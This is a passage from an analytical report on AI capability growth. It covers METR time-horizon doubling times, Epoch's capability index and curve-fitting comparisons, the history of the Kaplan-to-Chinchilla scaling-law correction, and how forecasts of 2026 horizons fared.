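| March 2025 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| March 2025 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Latest trend | About 110 days | 10-fold |

Measured capability kept growing exponentially through the arrival of reasoning models, but at a faster rate than before. In January 2026, a single trend line through all the data since 2019 still gave a doubling time of 196 days, because it averaged slow early growth with fast recent growth. The growth rate since 2023 was 50 percent higher than that line's, and the rate since 2024 was more than twice as high.

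The size of the change is less certain. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate and none for the 89-day one, which covers a shorter period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, which implied progress around 50 percent faster than before. The November 2026 rate is slower than the 89-day estimate, so it doesn't suggest that progress in public models sped up again during 2026, though the two suites contain different tasks.

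Some of the change in slope came from revisions to the tasks rather than from the models. When METR revised the suite in January, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so produce a slightly different trend.

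### Errors in task times and the flat stretch

By early 2026, the best models could complete so many of the tasks that the suite hardly distinguished them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than ten months of progress at the 89-day rate. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had timed people successfully on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. A change in the trend during the first half of 2026 would therefore have been very hard to detect.

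Errors in human times affect the time horizons more than the doubling time. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. METR treats each task's human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with uncertain human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

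ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that grows with task length, and such an error would affect the slope. METR may have introduced one by giving its harder tasks to stronger professionals. Suppose the recorded time for a five-minute task is correct, but a task that would take an ordinary expert eight hours is recorded as taking four because a stronger expert did it. The tasks are really 6.6 doublings apart but are recorded as 5.6 apart, so progress from one to the other would look 15 percent slower than it was.

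Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion, which comes from METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 models, which predicted held-out results better. On this curve, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

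The flat stretch matters for the apparent speed-up because models crossed it just as reasoning models arrived. On the January 2026 suite, METR puts the horizon of GPT-4o, from May 2024, at 5 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at about an hour, which is a doubling roughly every 82 days. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes, which gives a doubling time of about 113 days. The flat stretch probably exaggerated progress in 2024 and made the 89-day estimate too short. It cannot account for the whole speed-up, since horizons in the later period were all above 30 minutes and still doubled much faster than every 196 days. These doubling times are rough because each comes from only two models, but the 113-day figure is close to the November 2026 rate.

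### How the ECI is built and where it bends

A time horizon requires tasks with known human times, but Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can combine benchmarks that have none. Both measures belong to item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. In a common version, a model's expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

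where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the benchmark or question, and a how sharply the score rises with ability. As a(θ − b) increases from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, the score goes from 50 percent to 73, 88 and 95. The score flattens even though ability rises in equal steps. Models need not all take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary unit, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Scores also change as Epoch AI updates the index. Between two versions, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3, which put GPT-5.2 ahead.

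Epoch AI found a break in the trend in April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90 percent faster, at about 15 points a year instead of 8. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in October 2024, a month after the release of o1. Reasoning models could explain the October acceleration but not the April break, which came five months before o1.

A later analysis by Epoch AI split the data by type of model. Since September 2024, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The first reasoning model on the list, o1-mini, scored 136.6, while the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130.0. That gap is equal to more than a year of progress at 6 points a year.

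A jump like this can make a break appear too early. If an analyst fits two lines that have to meet, the second line must start before the jump to reach the higher scores after it. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, each point of the jump moves the fitted break earlier by an eighth of a year, or about six and a half weeks. A jump of just over 3 points would move it from September back to April.

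The rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is an imperfect estimate of how fast models would have improved without reasoning models. After o1 appeared, developers had less reason to push non-reasoning models as far as they could, and GPT-4.5 set the last record among them in February 2025. Part of the difference between the two slopes may therefore be due to developers shifting their effort to reasoning models.

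### Eight curves and four measures

A break found with one type of curve might disappear with another. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. In these equations, y is the score and t the time since the first model in the data:

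| Curve | Equation | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Can jump and then settle at a new constant rate |
| Line with at most one break | Straight on each side of any break | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
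| Power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

The study uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a single line means that the horizon grows exponentially. The exponential curve in the logarithm means that the horizon's doubling time keeps getting shorter.

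Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. It fitted each curve to models released up to a certain date, predicted the scores of later models and measured the error. Then it added the next model to the data and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI chose in advance to use the error over the six months after each cutoff as its main test. It also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first.

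More frequent releases can make progress look faster even when it isn't. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with four versions of the data, including one that used only record-setting models and one that filled in values for the days between records. The main conclusions stayed the same.

There was strong evidence that progress on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics had accelerated since 2023. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best across these three measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then progressed about two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the study does not establish whether reasoning models brought one lasting increase in the rate of progress or whether progress keeps accelerating. The two possibilities give similar forecasts over six months but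 very different ones over several years.

Epoch AI also had the benefit of hindsight when it gave reasoning models a separate trend line, because they had already turned out to be different. The split doesn't isolate one cause, since heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Epoch AI cautions that the label "reasoning" covers all of them imperfectly.

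The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it appears, because they cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A flaw common to such benchmarks could make all three accelerate.

WeirdML was the exception. A single line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If that explains the result, the faster trend may apply mainly to the kind of work developers trained their models to do. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real change.

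### Horizons without written reasoning

Researchers can partly separate these causes by testing models without letting them reason in writing. Redwood Research did this on 43 benchmarks and found that time horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's time horizons grew 3.6-fold a year in its long-run trend and about tenfold a year in its latest one. Written reasoning and the training that supports it therefore seem to account for much of the recent pace.

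Requiring a reasoning model to answer at once is only a partial control, because it removes the extra computation for each answer but not the effects of reinforcement learning on the model's parameters. Some of the gap between the two trends may also come from the tasks, since METR's models work through many steps with tools while the other measurement requires an immediate answer. Even before o1, models in METR's tests could write out intermediate steps.

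The slower trend may also have ended. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates the model's time horizon without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) and places it well above the earlier trend. If the estimate is right, longer reasoning cannot be the only cause of recent progress, because the model has also improved at answering immediately. Better pretraining or lasting effects of reinforcement learning could explain that improvement. But existing benchmarks include too few long tasks to measure such a strong model, and the estimate relies on assumptions about longer benchmarks that do not yet exist.

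### Tasks that developers train for

*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's trend may not apply to other work because it measures the skills that developers are trying hardest to improve. OpenAI, for example, has openly aimed its Codex models at these skills. The essay doesn't claim that developers are targeting the plot itself, but a developer could raise its score by collecting many machine-learning and cybersecurity problems and training on them. When the essay appeared, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two more successes could raise a model's measured time horizon considerably.

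The January 2026 revision of the task suite reduced the uncertainty in these estimates. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the earlier suite and 2.3 times with the new one. Adding tasks makes the estimate less dependent on luck, but it doesn't help if developers train for the whole category of work that the tasks come from.

METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains, though the time horizons differ greatly. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The models it tested also do worse on messier tasks, and they succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it. Models can therefore improve at similar rates in several domains without being equally useful in all of them.

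The November 2026 tests included research tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI likewise reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier and have clearer checks.

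These results show lower performance, but performance could still be rising at the same rate. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is an improvement, but two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The faster trend since 2024 is well supported for work that a program can check, but nobody yet has a comparable series of measurements for other work.

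### A further acceleration at Anthropic

Trends in released models lag behind what developers have internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used information from the company to examine whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded more broadly that capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

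This acceleration probably does not double-count the arrival of reasoning models. Mowshowitz gives the period of comparison as March 2024 to October 2025, mostly after o1's release. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), gives it as the twelve months before October 2025, entirely after o1's release. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Mowshowitz adds that an earlier estimate was about 1.7-fold and that more recent internal models raised it to 1.9. The public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as much, from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Using Claude Opus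 5 as the endpoint instead, which was released in July with a slightly lower score, gives 18 points a year and an acceleration of only 1.4-fold. The public scores thus show acceleration, as METR's do, but the estimate depends heavily on one or two models.

METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose when they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that much of this material has several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR offered no decisive evidence about the cause.

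If AI research caused the change in the capability trend, the trend in algorithmic efficiency must have changed even more. If compute and efficiency had contributed equally to progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra estimates the required speedup at about 2.5 to 3 times. Such a change could bend the capability trend again without a new architecture or a new division of compute between training and inference.

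## How long re-measurement took and how forecasts fared meanwhile

When a regularity changes, forecasters keep using the old fit until someone publishes a better one. The best-documented case is the rule for splitting a compute budget between model size and data, which took a little over two years to correct. The mistaken rule and its replacement both came from dense transformers trained to predict text, so no transition caused the error.

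### Two rules for one budget

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Under these exponents, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways. They first trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of text and found which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute, which gave 0.50. Varying the model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets gave 0.49, and deriving the exponent from their loss equation, fitted to all the results, gave 0.46. By all three methods, model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, each by about 3.2 times when the compute budget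 grows tenfold.

The table compares the two rules at 10^21 FLOP and at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the training budget of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher.

| | 2020 rule | 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters at 10^21 FLOP | 4.7 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at 10^21 FLOP | 8 | 20 |
| Parameters at Gopher's budget | about 485 billion | 67 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget | 0.4 | 22 |

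Hoffmann and colleagues give both model sizes for 10^21 FLOP, and the figure of 485 billion comes from extending the 2020 formula in the way that reproduces their figure for it. Both rules give a model of roughly 1 billion parameters at about 10^20 FLOP. Above that point, the ratio between the two sizes grows by a factor of 1.7 for every tenfold increase in compute. The largest models in the 2020 experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, so the rules match near the top of the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured and diverge where developers extrapolated from the 2020 rule.

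Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rules by training a model of about the size each one recommended for 10^21 FLOP. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. It also did better than Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection.

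The large comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla was also trained with a different optimiser and a more precise copy of its parameters, and its larger training set may have contained more of the test material. The comparison at 10^21 FLOP avoids most of these problems because both models used the same training settings.

### What the old rule cost

Most of the largest models of 2020 and 2021 used about 300 billion training tokens, whatever their size. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 1.7 training tokens per parameter, Gopher used 1.1, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, used only 0.5. The developers of these models all put most of their additional compute into size, in line with the 2020 rule, though none followed it exactly.

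The loss equation with corrected constants gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute developers used. Under this equation, the reducible loss is 0.182 for Gopher and 0.157 for Chinchilla. With the best split of compute between model size and training data, a developer could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute actually used, GPT-3's with about 60 percent, and Megatron-Turing NLG's with about a third. These figures are approximate because the three models had different training data and the equation describes only one set of experiments.

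The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, so saving half to two thirds of the compute equaled five to eight months of growth. A forecaster who assumed that developers already split their compute well between model size and training data would have missed this one-time gain. The gain also showed up in test scores. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4 percent in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that score 15 months early.

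In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues gave one law for loss against compute and another for loss against the amount of data. Under their rule for allocating compute, data grows so slowly that the first law eventually predicts a lower loss than the second allows for that much text. They calculated that this would happen at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP), give or take a factor of ten, and warned that their laws must fail at or before that point.

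Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws contradicted each other at a level of compute that seemed far off in 2020, and they conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance there. A year later, Gopher's training budget came within a third of that level. In hindsight, the contradiction was probably a sign that their rule for dividing compute between model size and data recommended too little data.

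### Why the two rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning rates used in the 2020 experiments had made short training runs look worse than they were and distorted the rule. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training, and developers usually reduce it gradually towards the end, which lowers the final loss. The 2020 experiments planned this reduction over 130 billion tokens for every run, so a model that had seen much less text still had a high learning rate and a higher loss than it could have reached.

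Two teams tested this explanation in 2024 and found that the main causes lay elsewhere. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 result, then changed the setup one step at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size fell as follows:

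| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| With the last layer's compute counted | 0.71 |
| With a shorter warmup as well | 0.60 |
| With the learning-rate reduction matched to each run | 0.57 |
| With other settings tuned for each model size, and a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues adjusted that figure for batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Their unadjusted exponent was 0.88.

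The 2020 study's compute estimates left out the last layer, which turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer accounts for about 10 percent of the compute for the larger models in the reproduction, but about 90 percent for the smallest.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 setup, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Many small models would have done best with less training than that, so they had to process extra text to finish the warmup. This made small budgets appear to need more data and smaller models than they did. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

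The batch size caused a similar problem. With half a million tokens per batch, a small model trained for its best length is updated only a few hundred times, which is probably too few. Smaller batches helped only after the team also adjusted a setting that controls how strongly the optimiser smooths noise.

All three problems affect small models most. Because the errors shrink as models grow, they changed the exponent in the rule, whereas an error of the same size at every scale would have changed only the constant. For the same reason, the quality of the fit did not reveal the mistake. In the reproduction of the 2020 setup, a power law explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the best model size, almost exactly as much as in the corrected version.

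Hoffmann's team found the right rule but did not correctly identify what was wrong with the old one. They attributed the error to learning-rate reductions that were not matched to each run, but matching them lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup gave 0.50 with no reduction at all.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from a mathematical argument. The 2020 study left the vocabulary vectors out of its parameter counts. The number of parameters in these vectors grows in proportion to a model's width, while the number in the rest of the network grows roughly as the cube of the width. If N is the count without the vocabulary, the total is therefore about

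N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where the constant comes from the sizes of Hoffmann's models. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters outside the vocabulary. For a model with 10 billion, the vocabulary adds only about 1 percent.

Pearce and Song put this formula into Hoffmann's loss equation and simulated 20 models over the 2020 range of sizes, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. When they left the vocabulary out of both parameters and compute, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones. The true relation in these units is a curve whose exponent approaches about 0.5 for large models, so the 2020 exponent was a reasonable local description of part of the curve. In an experiment with five models of up to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with the vocabulary counted and 0.74 without it.

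Pearce and Song consider counting the main cause, but in the experiments of Porian and colleagues it accounts for less than half of the fall from 0.84 to 0.50. They differ partly because Pearce and Song were trying to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73 and did not examine warmup. The results of Porian and colleagues deserve more weight because their experiments used about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song's small experiment and roughly matched the scale of the 2020 study. However, they tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, Hoffmann's ratio, which could have favoured his rule. They estimated that this had little effect.

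Two of the errors partly cancelled. Poor settings made the loss of small models too high, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made their compute look too low. The original curve of best loss against compute therefore nearly matches the corrected one over the range of these experiments. Forecasters who used it to predict loss were misled much less than developers who used the same experiments to choose a model size.

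A lack of compute does not explain the delay. The final version of the experiment, including the search for good settings, took about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/1,600 of Gopher's training compute. But the team had the advantage of knowing which answer it was trying to explain.

### An error in the correction

One of the three methods in the 2022 paper, fitting an equation for the loss, also had a fault. At Chinchilla's scale, it gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the equation gave smaller optimal model sizes than the other methods did and attributed this to a slight curve in the data.

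In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to the fitting software, which had stopped too early because the 2022 team averaged the errors over all training runs instead of adding them up. One of that team's lead authors confirmed this. The published confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. It would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02.

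The rule of equal growth survived because two of the methods did not depend on this fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the main results hold after sizeable changes to the data. But anyone who used the published equation to calculate the best model size for a new budget got a ratio of tokens to parameters that was wrong by a factor of more than three. That error went uncorrected for 25 months, almost as long as the one in the 2020 rule.

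Such mistakes are easy to repeat. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the equation, training setup and fitting method can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed for replication. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitting software left two constants almost exactly at their starting values in 183 of 900 fits of Kaplan's equation.

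The same study shows how much a law depends on the runs used to fit it. It fitted both equations only to runs with one ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict results for models with other ratios. Kaplan's equation had an average R² of 0.50 and Hoffmann's 0.78, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Many developers now train models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, so a law fitted only near the compute-optimal ratio could mislead them.

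Researchers are still revising the equation behind the rule that model size and data should grow together, though the rule itself has lasted since 2022. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 equations. On one large collection of runs, the combined equation reduced the error of Hoffmann's equation by about two thirds for larger models and by more than half for larger datasets, but it was only slightly better for the runs farthest from the fitted data.

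### Delays in four cases

The first of two delays in this history is the time from a method's first large demonstration to the first published law for it. The second is the time from that law to a version that either predicted larger runs or survived a serious attempt at correction. The table applies the same definitions to the other cases, counting the first new estimate of a trend as its first law.

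| Regularity | First large demonstration | First law | Time to first law | Tested or corrected version | Further time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and compute split for transformers | June 2017 | January 2020 | 31 months | March 2022 | 26 months |
| Loss of sparse transformers | January 2021 | February 2022 | 13 months | February 2024 | 24 months |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | September 2024 | October 2025 | 13 months | Partial tests in 2026 | Unfinished after 14 months |
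| Capability trends with reasoning models | September 2024 | Late 2025 to January 2026 | About 15 months | November 2026 | About 10 months |

Judged by the time to the first law, most of the large apparent speedup in measuring new methods since 2017 depends on the choice of starting point. The transformer began as a translation model, while the 2020 law describes general language models. If the count starts with GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from February 2019, the first law took only 11 months.

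For sparse models, the table counts from Google's Switch Transformer, which had more than a trillion parameters. Counting from GShard, Google's sparse translation model of June 2020, would make the delay 20 months, and counting from the sparse LSTM of January 2017 would make it five years. For capability trends, the table counts from the release of o1, but the trend in Epoch AI's index changes slope in April 2024, and counting from then would add five months.

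With GPT-2, the Switch Transformer and o1 as starting points, the first measurement took between 11 and about 15 months in all four cases. Four cases are too few to establish a regularity, especially since their starting dates could be chosen differently, but they give no strong evidence that the first measurement now comes sooner.

The further delay depends less on the starting date than on what counts as a successful test. In both pretraining cases it was about two years, and in both the first law was wrong about large models. The 2020 rule made them too large for their data, and Clark's law for sparse models predicted that the benefit of experts would disappear as models grew. Both studies had planned every run around roughly 130 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out this weakness in Clark's study a month after it appeared, but training enough models on varying amounts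 of text to replace the law took another 23 months.

The date for sparse models is also generous, because Krajewski's law of February 2024 corrected the direction of Clark's prediction but probably overstated the advantage of sparse models. The joint law of early 2025 predicted its held-out runs much more closely. If the delay is measured to that law instead, the second delay was about three years.

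For reinforcement learning, the length of the delay depends even more on what counts as a test. Khatri's team published its sigmoid with a test, predicting the later part of runs from the earlier part, so on a loose definition there was no second delay. But the law has not yet predicted the result for a larger model, which is the purpose of the pretraining laws. Cheng's 2026 comparison found that a sigmoid fitted one run better and a log-linear curve another, so the equation itself is still in doubt.

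Researchers can re-estimate capability trends using more released models and suitable tests, without special training runs, so early signs of faster growth came well before a firm result. METR suggested in March 2025, six months after o1, that growth might have sped up, and Greenblatt saw moderately faster progress that August. Both relied on few models, and METR confirmed a faster trend only in January 2026, using a larger set of tasks.

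### What laboratories measure privately

These dates show when outsiders could use a law. The developer of a new method often knows much earlier how it scales. OpenAI published its graph of o1's accuracy against reinforcement learning compute on the day it announced the model, so it had measured the relation before most people knew the method existed. Outsiders got an equation they could check 13 months later.

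Changes in capability trends can also take time to become public. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Such a threshold gives a company reason to track its own trend continuously. Anthropic's internal index began to rise faster in October 2025, but METR did not describe the change publicly until November 2026, in a heavily redacted report.

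Companies may also measure often in private. Davidson guesses that they compare their methods every few months. If so, a forecaster outside the companies would be using a fit that insiders have already replaced several times.

Earlier access does not guarantee a correct law, though. The 2020 rule came from researchers at OpenAI, one of the best-placed organisations at the time. Over the next two years, at least five developers trained models on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Any of them that had privately found about 20 to be better would have had a strong financial reason to use that ratio, so their choices suggest that the error persisted inside the laboratories for much of the time it did outside.

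### Forecasts made before and after the new estimates

The first forecasts about reasoning models predicted faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would drive very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August. METR's conference paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a horizon of only about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, so models were still about two doublings away. They passed eight hours in February 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Six months is a small error for such a forecast, but the shortfall in August was enough to persuade Greenblatt that progress was only moderately faster than before.

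Five months later, on 14 January 2026, Cotra made the opposite mistake when forecasting the longest time horizon that METR would measure on its software tasks by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Extending the old trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours gave somewhat less than 20 hours, which Cotra raised a little because recent growth might have been faster.

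The choice of trend made a large difference. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, the estimates that METR published in January and November 2026 imply these horizons for the end of 2026:

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All data since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023, January 2026 estimate | 131 days | 45 hours |
| November 2026 estimate | About 110 days | 67 hours |
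| Since 2024, January 2026 estimate | 89 days | 122 hours |

Cotra's median was close to the value in the first row. After little more than a year of extrapolation, the old trend gives a horizon two to six times shorter than the newer trends do.

Cotra revised the forecast on 5 March, seven weeks after making it. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after its predecessor, with more than twice the time horizon. METR's suite then had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year.

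In Faisal's account of the November 2026 results from Kinniment and colleagues, the best recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. If this refers to the 50 percent time horizon, it is at the upper end of the range Cotra gave in January and well below the March forecast. With a doubling every 110 days, the six weeks left in the year would raise it by only about 30 percent.

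Forecasts of the level are hard to score because the measurements are so uncertain. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would mean that the 40-hour figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The January median is inside that range and the March figure is just outside it. METR had also added longer and more open-ended tasks by November, so the new horizon isn't strictly the quantity Cotra forecast.

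The growth rate gives a clearer result, because the same reanalysis changed doubling times by less than 10 percent. Cotra's January median implies a doubling about every 185 days from Claude Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026, and the March figure implies one about every 95 days. METR's latest estimate, about 110 days, is much closer to the March forecast. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in task difficulty ends at 30 minutes, so it does not affect this comparison.

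Cotra also predicted in March that METR would struggle through the end of the year to build tasks hard enough to measure models, and that the idea of a time horizon might break down for projects lasting weeks. People can usually divide such projects into smaller pieces, so a model that reliably handles a week's work might complete much longer projects. This prediction has held up fairly well. METR did produce a longer suite, but the title of its November report describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

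### The slowdown that had not appeared

Another forecast from early 2026 put the doubling time of horizons at about three and a half months but predicted that growth would slow that year and return to the old doubling time of seven months by 2027. The reasoning was that developers had started with little reinforcement learning and could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once reinforcement learning used a large share of that compute, it could grow only as fast as the total.

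For example, Khatri's team estimated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so a developer could increase reinforcement learning compute about 27-fold before it equalled pretraining compute. If total compute also grows fivefold a year, reinforcement learning compute would have to increase more than a hundredfold to equal pretraining compute within one year. After that, both can grow only about fivefold a year unless reinforcement learning takes compute away from pretraining.

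In November 2026, METR's doubling time was about 110 days, so the predicted slowdown had not clearly begun. The doubling time had risen from 89 days in January, which is the predicted direction, but the rise is small and the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The forecast allowed the slowdown to come as late as 2027, so it has not been proved wrong yet.

In any case, the level of the horizon after one year would not have shown whether growth had slowed. Suppose the growth rate fell steadily during 2026 from one doubling every 3.5 months to one every seven. Horizons would then grow about sixfold over the year, compared with about elevenfold without a slowdown. This 1.8-fold difference is smaller than the possible error in the horizon estimates. Only the slope near the end of the year could distinguish the two outcomes, and few models contribute to estimates of it.

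According to a 2025 argument about the same mechanism, reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in the largest models, such as Grok 4. This led to a more specific prediction: if the acceleration then stopped, the total effect would be a one-time shift of the old trend forward by less than a year.

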